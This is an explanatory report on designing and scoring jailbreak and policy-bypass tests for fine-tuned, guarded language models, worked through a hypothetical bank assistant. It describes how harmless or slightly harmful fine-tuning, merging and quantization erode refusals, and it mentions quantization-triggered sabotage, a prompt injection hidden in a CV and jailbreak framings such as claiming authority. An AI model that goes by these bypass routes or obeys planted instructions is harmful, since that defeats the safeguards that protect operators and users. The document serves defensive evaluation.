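# Jailbreak and policy-bypass testing of fine-tuned and guarded AI models: design, scoring and reporting

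## Background: customised models, guardrails and the attempts to get past them

Jailbreak and policy-bypass testing means deliberately attacking an AI system to measure how often its users could make it break its rules. The systems tested usually begin as general-purpose language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to reply to whatever a user types. Organisations adapt these models for customer service, legal drafting or medical note-taking, often by training them further on their own data, and many then add filters. Any of these steps can change which requests the system refuses, so a test of the original model is weak evidence about the adapted one.

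### How a model comes to refuse

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal processing units act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights in two broad stages. Pre-training runs the model over billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably refuse requests. Models learn to refuse mostly in the second stage, post-training, when developers fine-tune them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, to adapt it to a task or style.

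To teach refusal this way, developers include dangerous requests paired with polite refusals among the examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that the training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples, $x$ is a request, $y$ is the reply to it, and $y_t$ is the reply's $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word). The term $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that token, given the request and the reply so far. Training adjusts the weights to make the example replies more probable. The formula is the same for refusals as for any other reply, so the model learns to decline some requests in the same way that it learns to answer others with a recipe. Earlier research cited in the paper found that a training set with about 5%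 refusals is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic requests. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency that developers can instil with relatively few examples and that later training can weaken.

Developers usually train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In adversarial training, developers write attacks themselves and train the model to handle them. This requires specific examples of failure, so developers are always somewhat behind whoever is inventing new attacks.

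The wording of a request can matter more than its content. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a fireworks material but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to focus on the safety of its answer rather than the user's apparent intent. Each answer earned a reward $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer earned nothing however helpful it was. A model trained this way may reply to a doubtful request with general information and leave out the dangerous detail, so a tester can't assume that every answer other than a refusal breaks a rule.

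*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models. The goal was refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability and could still be corrected through small edits. No method met all three criteria.

### The parts of a guarded system

An organisation that adapts a model can add protection at several points. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak research, sorts defences by where they act: on the request before it reaches the model, in the system prompt, in the weights, on the answer as the model writes it, or on the finished answer.

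Many organisations customise an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. They can run it on their own computers and fine-tune it as they like, but they inherit its flaws, and the original developer can't push a repair to their copy. Fine-tuning may alter every weight. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), for example, retrained all of a model with about seven billion weights to repair its refusals. A method that needs less computing leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set, called an adapter. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained an adapter on only 160 examples, half of them harmful requests with short refusals and half ordinary requests with answers, and then merged it into the model.

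A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind of adapter, learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ for a weight matrix $W$ and adds their product, so that the new matrix is $W + BA$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. *Before Retrieval Begins* uses an adapter of rank 16, for which $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of that. Merging the adapter can still change any entry of $W$, so its small size does not guarantee a small change in the model's behaviour. Each training run or further pass over the data produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and two checkpoints from the same run may refuse different requests.

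A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's message to describe the assistant's job, and it does not change the model's weights. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of telling a model that it is a helpful and concise financial assistant. The model receives the operator's instructions and the user's message through the same channel, so the user's text can sometimes override the operator's.

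Guardrails sit outside the model. A guardrail is a filter that checks requests (an input filter) or answers (an output filter) and can block them. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) writes the whole arrangement as

$$\text{Filter}(\text{LLM}(\text{Filter}(P)))$$

where $P$ is the user's request and LLM is the language model. The inner filter acts first. If it lets the request through, the model writes an answer, and the outer filter passes, alters or blocks that answer. What finally reaches the user is the delivered response. An attack on the guarded system succeeds only if it gets past both filters and the delivered response still contains what the attacker wanted.

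Microsoft's documentation for the Azure OpenAI service describes a typical commercial arrangement. By default, filters check both requests and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. They block anything above a medium severity threshold and return an error that names the category. A jailbreak detector checks requests only. Customers can change these settings. The default text categories don't cover an operator's own business rules, so a bank or insurer that relied on the defaults would have no filter for breaches of those rules.

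Filters that check requests and answers separately can miss harm that is clear only from the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's remedy, a filter that reads the answer as the model writes it, along with the request. The researchers also had to limit false blocks, which are permitted requests that the model refuses or a guardrail stops. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. The filter can't wrongly block more traffic than it flags, so these figures are upper limits on the false blocks it causes.

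The system under test is the exact combination of checkpoint, system prompt, settings and guardrails, so the model's name alone doesn't identify it. Changing any of these parts makes a different system, which may give a different result.

### Jailbreaks, policy bypasses and neighbouring problems

A jailbreak is a request worded or arranged to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker turns a harmful request $P_{harm}$, which the model would normally refuse, into a new request $P_j = T(P_{harm})$, where $T$ might be a change of wording, language or framing. The attack succeeds if the answer to $P_j$ fulfils the intent of $P_{harm}$. Scorers compare the answer with the original request because the altered one may no longer reveal what the attacker wanted.

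A plain forbidden request is the case where $T$ changes nothing. If the system complies, it has failed without being tricked, because of a gap in its training or filters. It helps to try plain requests first, since without that baseline testers can't tell how much a jailbreak adds.

Policy bypass means getting a system to break its operator's own rules, whether or not the answer would be harmful elsewhere. For example, a bank may forbid its assistant to recommend a particular investment fund, although newspaper columnists regularly recommend funds. General refusal training gives little protection in this case because the model's developer did not know about the bank's rule. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) provides a benchmark of 225 requests, 25 for each of nine organisational policies, some compliant and some not. In a few, the user borrows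 a jailbreaking technique, such as claiming an important position in the organisation. Policy bypass therefore overlaps with jailbreaking, but it may need only a polite, direct question.

Such rules are also harder to test outside the real product. The chatbots in *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) are reconstructions of organisations' assistants and, according to the paper, lack some of the internal tools, customer account data and unpublished policies that a working assistant would have.

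Prompt injection, at least in the narrower sense of instructions that a third party plants in text, is a different problem. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate never uses the system, and the recruiter, who does, has done nothing wrong. The attack is possible because a language model has no inherent boundary between instructions and data.

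The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are used inconsistently. Microsoft labels its jailbreak detector "user prompt injection attack", and Willison (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected when an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy classified jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", because the attacker is the system's main user, and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for planted text. For test design, it is useful to distinguish the two by who writes the hostile text. A jailbreak tester plays a dishonest user, while a prompt injection tester plays an outsider and needs documents or web pages for the system to read.

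A capability test, by contrast, measures what a model can do when nothing restricts it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, note that developers train models to resist misuse even when the models have potentially dangerous knowledge. A refusal is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. It would also be a mistake to infer knowledge from compliance, since a model that stops refusing may give useless advice because it lacks the knowledge.

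### From single examples to success rates

People found the first jailbreaks by hand, using role-play or hidden instructions to bypass the safety training of widely used models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and published the examples. From 2023 researchers automated the search, some with mathematical optimisation and others by having a second language model write and refine the attacks. Shared benchmarks followed in 2024. HarmBench brought together 510 harmful behaviours, 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), while JailbreakBench aimed to make results reproducible. Both are now outdated as measures of what attackers can do. Many leading models resist most of the well-known older techniques, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though people keep finding new ones. A good score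 against the attacks of 2024 is therefore weak evidence that a system deployed today will resist current attacks.

The purpose of testing changed along with the tools. A single example proves that a failure is possible, and for some purposes that is enough. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers increasingly want a number, to compare two systems or show that a safeguard has helped. Such a number depends on choices made at every stage of the test.

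### One test from beginning to end

A hypothetical bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about accounts, cards and fees. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on its customer service transcripts, writes a system prompt, and adds an input filter and an output filter. Its testers then attack the assistant before launch.

The testers begin by setting goals, each of which is one forbidden result that they will try to obtain. The invented bank chooses 200. Half are general harms that almost any operator would forbid, such as usable help with a phishing message. The other 100 are breaches of the bank's own rules, such as recommending a particular fund, promising a refund that only a manager may grant, or revealing how the bank identifies suspicious payments. For each goal, the testers write down in advance what would count as reaching it.

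Next, testers attempt each goal once or many times, in different wordings or over several turns of conversation. The attempt budget sets the number of tries per goal. Some attacks are adaptive, meaning the tester changes them in response to how the system behaves.

The testers run the goals against the fine-tuned model alone and against the complete system with its guardrails on. They save every response and record which filter, if any, acted. For the complete system, only the delivered response counts, because the customer never sees a forbidden answer that the output filter stops.

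A judge then decides from each response whether the attack reached its goal. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model, and all three make mistakes.

From these verdicts comes the attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals counted as reached under a stated attempt budget and judge. With $N$ goals and $K$ attempts at each,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{k=1,\dots,K} J_{ik}$$

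where $J_{ik}$ is 1 if the judge counts attempt $k$ at goal $i$ as a success and 0 otherwise. The maximum means that one success is enough for the goal to count. This is the any-of-K rate; with a single attempt per goal it becomes the one-shot rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading because it sounds like a share of attacks. Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of four goals. Four attempts succeed on the first goal, one on the second and none on the other two. Five of the 20 attempts succeed, or 25%, but the ASR is 50% because the tester reaches two of the four goals. In the invented bank's test, each goal reached adds half a percentage point to the overall rate, whether the assistant gave way once or on every try.

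In the last stage, the bank's managers decide whether to launch the assistant, send it back for changes, or launch it with fewer functions. They need separate ASR figures for general harms and for breaches of bank rules, because the two problems require very different remedies. An overall rate of 5% could mean unauthorised refund promises to ten customers or ten sets of working instructions for fraud.

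## How fine-tuning changes what a model refuses

A team that fine-tunes a well-tested model may see no need to test the result. In the invented bank, the reasoning might go like this:

1. The original model refuses nearly all harmful requests, as its developer's tests showed.
2. The bank's training data contain nothing harmful.
3. Training on harmless data does not weaken refusals.
4. So the bank's model will also refuse nearly all harmful requests.

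The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise is false. People tend to leave it unstated because it seems obvious.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi, Peter Henderson and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Stanford HAI's policy brief on that work, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), reports that ten harmful examples were enough to make both models answer most harmful requests, and that the training cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. Popular datasets with no harmful content also weakened refusals, although by less, so a customer with ordinary aims could make a model less safe without knowing it.

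In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada (2025) measured how much this effect varies. They used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, which have about one billion and seven billion weights. They trained each model on Dolly and on Alpaca, two public collections of general questions and instructions with answers, using versions that contained no safety-related questions. Each training run made five passes over 14,624 examples and saved a checkpoint after every pass. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds, numbers that fix the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. This produced 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment on the cause of the damage produced 50 more.

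The researchers gave every checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with ten requests in each of 44 categories, including insults, financial crime and unqualified medical advice. They used the plain wording of each request, with no jailbreaks. A classifier then labelled each answer by whether it gave substantial help. The harmfulness score was the share of requests that received such help, which is in effect a success rate with one attempt per request.

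Harmfulness rose substantially for both models on both datasets. Further passes over the data either raised it again or left it at the higher level. After four passes over Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B scored between 0.73 and 0.82 when only the seed changed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

Part of that range may come from randomness in the answers. A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and a setting called temperature, $T$, controls how these scores become probabilities:

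$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a sampling temperature near zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures it picks others more often, so the same request can get different answers. Fraser and colleagues tested at 0 and 0.7. The Llama checkpoints were more harmful on average at 0.7, but the two ranges overlapped enough that a team with only one training run might have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference for Mistral. When they repeated the test five times on the same checkpoint at 0.7, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One checkpoint rebuked the user for a hateful request on one run and wrote racist abuse on another.

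They also measured how abusive the answers to hate-speech requests were, leaving out refusals. After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more abusive on average and more variable. Llama's average hardly changed, even though Llama answered more of the unsafe requests in the full benchmark. A count of refusals would not show this difference.

To investigate the cause, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in both datasets and then trained it on its own answers. The training procedure was unchanged, but the answers contained little that was new to the model. Harmfulness ended only slightly above the original model's level and far below the level reached by training on the datasets' answers. After one pass over the Dolly questions, it had fallen below the original model's level. This suggests that the content or format of new answers increases harmfulness, rather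 than the training procedure itself, although the experiment used only one small model. The invented bank can't avoid the problem by choosing familiar data, because it is fine-tuning the model to teach it new answers.

### Which data do the most damage

Some kinds of harmless data weaken refusals much more than others. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. For seven of the models, they trained adapters on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave 21 versions per dataset. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21, Dolly in 18, a set of programming instructions in 15 and medical exam questions in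 none. School maths problems weakened refusals in only one model, OLMo-2-13B, where the share of harmful requests answered rose by 23 to 35 percentage points.

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) found lower refusal rates in 15 of 16 fine-tuned models. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks. A dash marks a combination the study did not include.

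| Original model | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Training on code lowered one model's refusal rate by about 65 percentage points and barely lowered another's, so the type of training data is a poor guide to how a particular model's refusals will change. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table could be due to the random seed. Results also depend on the benchmark. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another.

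### Why it happens

A fine-tuned model might refuse less because its internal processing no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still separates them but this no longer leads to a refusal. Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

Cao and colleagues distinguished the two with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes text. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests in each original model and then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They took readings at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer begins, which belongs to the fixed formatting that follows every request. The separation between the two kinds of request is

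$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where the $\mu$ terms are the average probe scores for each kind and $\sigma$ is their pooled standard deviation. Dividing the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original's gives the share of the separation that remains.

At the end of the request, this share was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, its median was 0.38 in the versions with weakened refusals and 0.87 in the rest. The weakened versions' activations still contained the information that a request was harmful, but just before the answer they looked more like those for a harmless request. On requests from sources that the probes had not seen, the median share at the end of the request was lower in the weakened versions, at 0.84. Probes also can't show that a model uses the information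 they detect, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra safety training and fine-tuned a copy of it on 100 harmless examples. They then ran harmful requests through both models and replaced the copy's final-layer activations, at the point where the answer begins, with those of the safer model. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing words over complying ones. Training on ten safety examples also brought the attack success rate back to 0%. Such a quick recovery would be hard to explain if the model had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognising harm to refusing.

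They also tested a rival explanation, that a few unusual examples shift the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety training. If so, leaving those examples out should protect the model. Leaving them out helped in some cases, but the attack success rate still exceeded 52% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least.

The training method affects how quickly a model loses its refusals. When Guo and colleagues retrained all the weights of the standard Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples, its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on a general knowledge test also fell by almost 14 points, which an attentive team would notice. When they trained a LoRA adapter on the same examples, the attack success rate was only 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the adapter version reached 44.8%, but its knowledge score was only about three points below the original's. An adapter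 delays the loss of refusals, but ordinary quality checks might not reveal that loss when it happens.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, compare the training answers with what the original model would have done. A cautious model refuses some harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. If the training data contain helpful answers to such requests, the model learns to answer them, and this can carry over to requests that really are harmful. The invented bank's transcripts could easily have this effect, since customers ask about stolen cards, blocked payments and how a particular scam works. Ordinary harmless data did comparatively little damage in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so this effect is unlikely to explain every case.

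These findings fit the experiment in which Llama was trained on its own answers. Both Cao's and Guo's teams found the change in the opening of the model's replies, and training a model on its own answers should do little to alter how it begins a reply.

### Doubts about the other two premises

The original model's test results may be accurate but cover the wrong requests. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, and the quality of its decisions improved. On requests that invited unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that used a characteristic such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages would fit a set of only 24 requests, in which 8.3% is two refusals, so the fall to zero is weak evidence that fine-tuning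 did damage. The original 8.3% matters more, because it shows that the model was already failing on lending requests while refusing over 90% of general harmful ones. The invented bank would likewise learn little from the developer's tests about breaches of its own rules.

The claim that the training data are harmless also needs checking. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a vision-language model on data in which 10% of the examples expressed racial stereotypes. Its misalignment score on unrelated questions about images rose from about 1 to 39 out of 100. They had written the examples to be harmful and scored the worst of three answers, so a few bad transcripts would probably have a smaller effect. Still, thousands of customer service conversations may include some in which staff insulted a customer or promised refunds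 without authority.

Automated auditors can help inspect a dataset. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent to do this for companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models. The agent can read the training data, query the model before and after training, run a benchmark of harmful requests and write code. It then gives the training job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it with different sets of tools in more than 1,400 audits of eight malicious and five benign fine-tunes.

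With all its tools, the agent detected malicious training in 90 of 160 audits of malicious models (56.2%), with one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection fell to 6.2%. Reading the dataset was the most useful single tool, but alone it detected only 23.1% at the 1% false-alarm rate, and the benchmark alone detected 19.4%. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so a newer model might do better.

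Some of the false alarms were partly justified. One benign model, trained on a language with few written sources, occasionally answered harmful requests, although not very usefully. The researchers had labelled the five models benign because of the purpose of their training, which does not guarantee that the models still refused harmful requests. For the same reason, the invented bank could not treat a low risk score as a pass. The agent was built to find malicious customers, but the bank's problem is accidental damage, which Egler and colleagues say is still difficult to detect.

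### Larger models and hosted models

Many of these experiments used models with eight billion weights or fewer, and some of the models are now several years old. Larger and newer models might keep more of their refusals. Cao and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 at three sizes give some support for this. After adapter training on instruction data, the version with 8 billion weights answered 23% to 34% of harmful requests, up from 3.1%, and the version with 32 billion answered 13% to 22%, up from 2.1%. The larger model's rate rose less, but it crossed the ten-point threshold in all nine runs.

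Even large models are vulnerable to deliberately harmful training. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights refused only about 1% of unsafe requests after such training. The effect of fine-tuning the largest models on harmless data is less clear. Cao and colleagues tested no models above 32 billion weights, and Guo and colleagues call the behaviour of frontier models an open question.

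Fine-tuning hosted models through the provider's service has had mixed effects on safety. In 2023, it made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse fewer harmful requests. When Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca in 2025, it became less harmful on average than the original. However, scores varied widely between seeds, and some of the tuned model's answers to hateful requests were more abusive than anything from the original. OpenAI's log showed that it automatically checked the tuned model against its usage policies. The researchers suspect that other safeguards were also at work, but could not tell which of these reduced the harmfulness.

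A provider's safeguards can also fail against a determined customer. Egler and colleagues studied malicious fine-tunes of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all of which had got past OpenAI's existing defences.

The objection about size and age is therefore a good reason not to apply the numbers from small models to large ones. But it does not show that fine-tuning on harmless data is safe, since nobody can say how much a given large model will change without measuring it. The objection also offers little reassurance to the invented bank, which fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own computers and has no provider to check the result.

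### Testing the checkpoint that will be deployed

A test result applies to one checkpoint, so the bank needs a new test even if it retrains the model and changes only the seed. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, versions that differed only in the seed were a median of five percentage points apart in the share of harmful requests they answered, and the largest gap was 26 points. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds met the ten-point standard for weakened refusals and others did not.

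The number of training runs to test depends on the question. Comparing the safety of two training recipes requires several seeds of each, as Fraser and colleagues recommend. To decide whether to launch a particular assistant, the bank only needs to test the checkpoint it will launch, at the sampling temperature customers will get, although the measured rate will still be uncertain.

Merging also creates a new checkpoint. Developers use it to combine the skills of several fine-tuned models without further training. They subtract the original weights $\theta_0$ from each fine-tuned model's weights $\theta_i$ and add the differences back in chosen proportions $\lambda_i$:

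$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

Some merging methods also trim or rescale the differences first. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a harmless maths skill into several open models. On plain harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did no worse than before. The attack success rate for Mistral-7B, which had weaker refusals to begin with, rose from 48% to more than 50%.

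The merged Llama and Qwen models looked about equally safe on plain requests, but the researchers also tried a set of published jailbreak templates, which succeeded on 22% to 24% of goals with Llama and 66% to 76% with Qwen. Merging had passed on much of this weakness from the original Qwen model. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merged Llama-2 models answered almost no plain harmful requests, which is good evidence that merging does not always damage refusals. However, Ma and colleagues' results show why a test after merging should also include jailbreaks.

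Before launch, many teams compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format, using models with up to about seven billion weights. In nine combinations, text quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common formats that typically store weights in four bits. The number of bits is not enough to predict the effect, because Q4_K_M, another format of roughly four bits, changed judged refusal rates by less than three points in all six models.

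Attackers can also use compression to sabotage a model. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites research in which attackers prepared models that behaved well at full precision and badly after quantization. An organisation that tests a downloaded model only before compressing it could miss the bad behaviour, so the invented bank should test the compressed version.

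Repairs need the same testing, because they also change the model's weights. The ten safety examples that restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiment may also have changed the model's answers to ordinary customers.

Quicker checks can help a team decide which checkpoints to test fully first. Cao and colleagues' probe takes a reading just before the answer begins, so it doesn't require generating any answers. It ranked the fine-tuned versions of a given model fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened, but its readings were not comparable between models. Qwen3-32B kept more of the separation measured by the probe than any other model, yet its refusals weakened by 11 to 20 points. Some Gemma versions kept less of it and answered at most eight points more of the harmful requests. Kadadekar's check detects changes in the wording of refusals. It flagged all nine of the dangerous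 combinations and one borderline case, but he had set its thresholds on the same data and says that it needs recalibrating for other systems.

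## What counts as a violation of policy

Even when testers attack the right checkpoint, the success rate is meaningless unless they have settled which answers break a rule. Whoever judges the answers needs a written definition drawn from the organisation's policy, but most policies are too vague to use as they stand.

### General harms and an organisation's own rules

Half of the invented bank's goals are general harms, and half are breaches of its own rules. What counts as such a breach depends on who runs the assistant and whom it serves. *PluralisticBehaviorSuite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of legal services, where an assistant for the public must not give legal advice but one for lawyers should help them analyse cases.

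Tools built to detect general harms mostly miss breaches of this second kind. Varshney and colleagues used a language model to write 300 policies for realistic business uses in 30 industries, then asked six models for things the policies forbid. When the models had not seen the policies, 9.6% to 19.0% of their answers clearly broke them. A standard content-moderation model flagged at most 0.4% of the answers as unsafe.

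### A published test set with few clear violations

Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from another group's published study, ten for each of 16 categories of use that AI companies restrict. Even with no jailbreak, the original study counted 31% to 52% of the prompts as successes, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were not harmful. Several prompts about adult content asked for ordinary information, such as tips for using dating apps.

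The reviewers then compared the ten prompts on political activity with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy prohibited users from using the model to "perform or facilitate" political campaigning or lobbying, including creating campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Answering would clearly have violated this policy for one prompt and clearly not for two. The other seven were borderline.

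The reviewers examined Llama 3's answers. The model refused the clear case, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Many of the other prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, and a model that answers "yes" has not yet done it. Some never said the campaign was political. When asked for persuasive phone scripts, Llama 3 gave a template so generic that the reviewers doubted it was persuasive. For both harmless prompts, it only asked the user for more details.

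The original study reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. But just one of the ten prompts was a clear violation, so most of those successes must have come from borderline or harmless prompts. A stricter reader might count several of the borderline prompts as violations, but the rate would then depend on the reader's judgment as much as on the model's behavior.

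### From a written rule to a test item

*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably test a policy written as free-form text, because people interpret it differently. It proposes a structured format with exceptions and version numbers that both lawyers and programmers can read. Version numbers matter because policies change. OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since the 160 prompts appeared, so the reviewers had to work out which version applied.

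In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots against short clauses in OpenAI's policy. They expanded one clause, "Don't compromise the privacy of others," into four more detailed prohibitions. These cover handling passwords and other sensitive identifiers, helping with unauthorised access or surveillance, giving practical guidance for phishing or impersonation, and enabling other activities that undermine the security of personal data.

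Suppose the invented bank's policy says, "The assistant must not give investment advice." The bank's testers could turn this rule into a test item in five steps.

1. They take the rule apart. *Beyond Single-Policy* represents a rule as $r = (\phi, \omega, \epsilon)$, where $\phi$ is the trigger that makes the rule apply, $\omega$ is the part of the answer it governs, and $\epsilon$ is what it requires or forbids. Here the trigger is a customer asking what to do with money. The rule governs anything the answer says about buying, selling or keeping investments, and it forbids recommendations. It leaves the assistant free to state published facts, such as a fund's fees.

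2. They fix the context. The assistant answers the public in the bank's app, and no human adviser reads its answers first. The same answer might be acceptable in an internal tool for the bank's advisers.

3. They decide what the asker is entitled to. Some rules bind only some users, and others have waivers. In one policy from *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails, a rule lapses if the user quotes a vendor's compliance certificate. But a dishonest user can type anything, so the bank decides that only the login counts. A customer who claims to be a financial adviser is still a customer.

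4. They describe the breach. The answer breaks the rule if it recommends that the customer buy, sell or keep an investment or a type of investment. A disclaimer doesn't cancel the recommendation. Explaining what an index fund is does not break the rule.

5. They grade the severity. Recommending a type of investment is low, recommending a named fund is medium, and recommending a named fund on the basis of the customer's own circumstances is high.

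One goal might be to make the assistant recommend a named fund to a customer who is about to retire. The bank's compliance staff should approve the wording of this goal, because the test's judge is meant to reproduce their ruling. Testers may also need legal help. For example, *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented bank whose policy forbids anything that counts as an investment recommendation under securities law. A tester with no legal training could not apply that rule alone.

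Some rules depend on facts that never appear in the conversation. Varshney and colleagues left out such rules, giving the example of one that allows medical advice if a physician has authorised it. The bank can keep them if its test records include each simulated user's real permissions.

### Scoring the request and the response separately

Severity can also depend on what the user was trying to do. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how graders at Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers and other clients, give each conversation two scores. The first is for what the user asked for. Graders set it before they read the model's answer, because a harmless answer can make a request look innocent and a dangerous one can make the same request look malicious. The second is for how much closer the answer brought the user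 to causing harm, which graders estimate by asking what the user would still have to supply. Someone who receives an explanation must still write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target.

Together, the scores determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. Even a little help counts as a failure if the request is openly malicious, but an answer to a defensive question fails only if it gives much more help. If the request names a victim, describing a method is enough to count as a failure. When the model writes a working scanner, a program that looks for weaknesses in a system, the finding is medium if the user asked to check their own code and critical if the user named a target.

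The invented bank could use this scheme for its 100 general harms, where a criminal and an honest customer may ask about the same scam. The scheme suits the investment rule less well, because an honest customer can lose as much money from bad advice as a dishonest one. For that rule, whether the asker is entitled to the advice matters more than why they want it.

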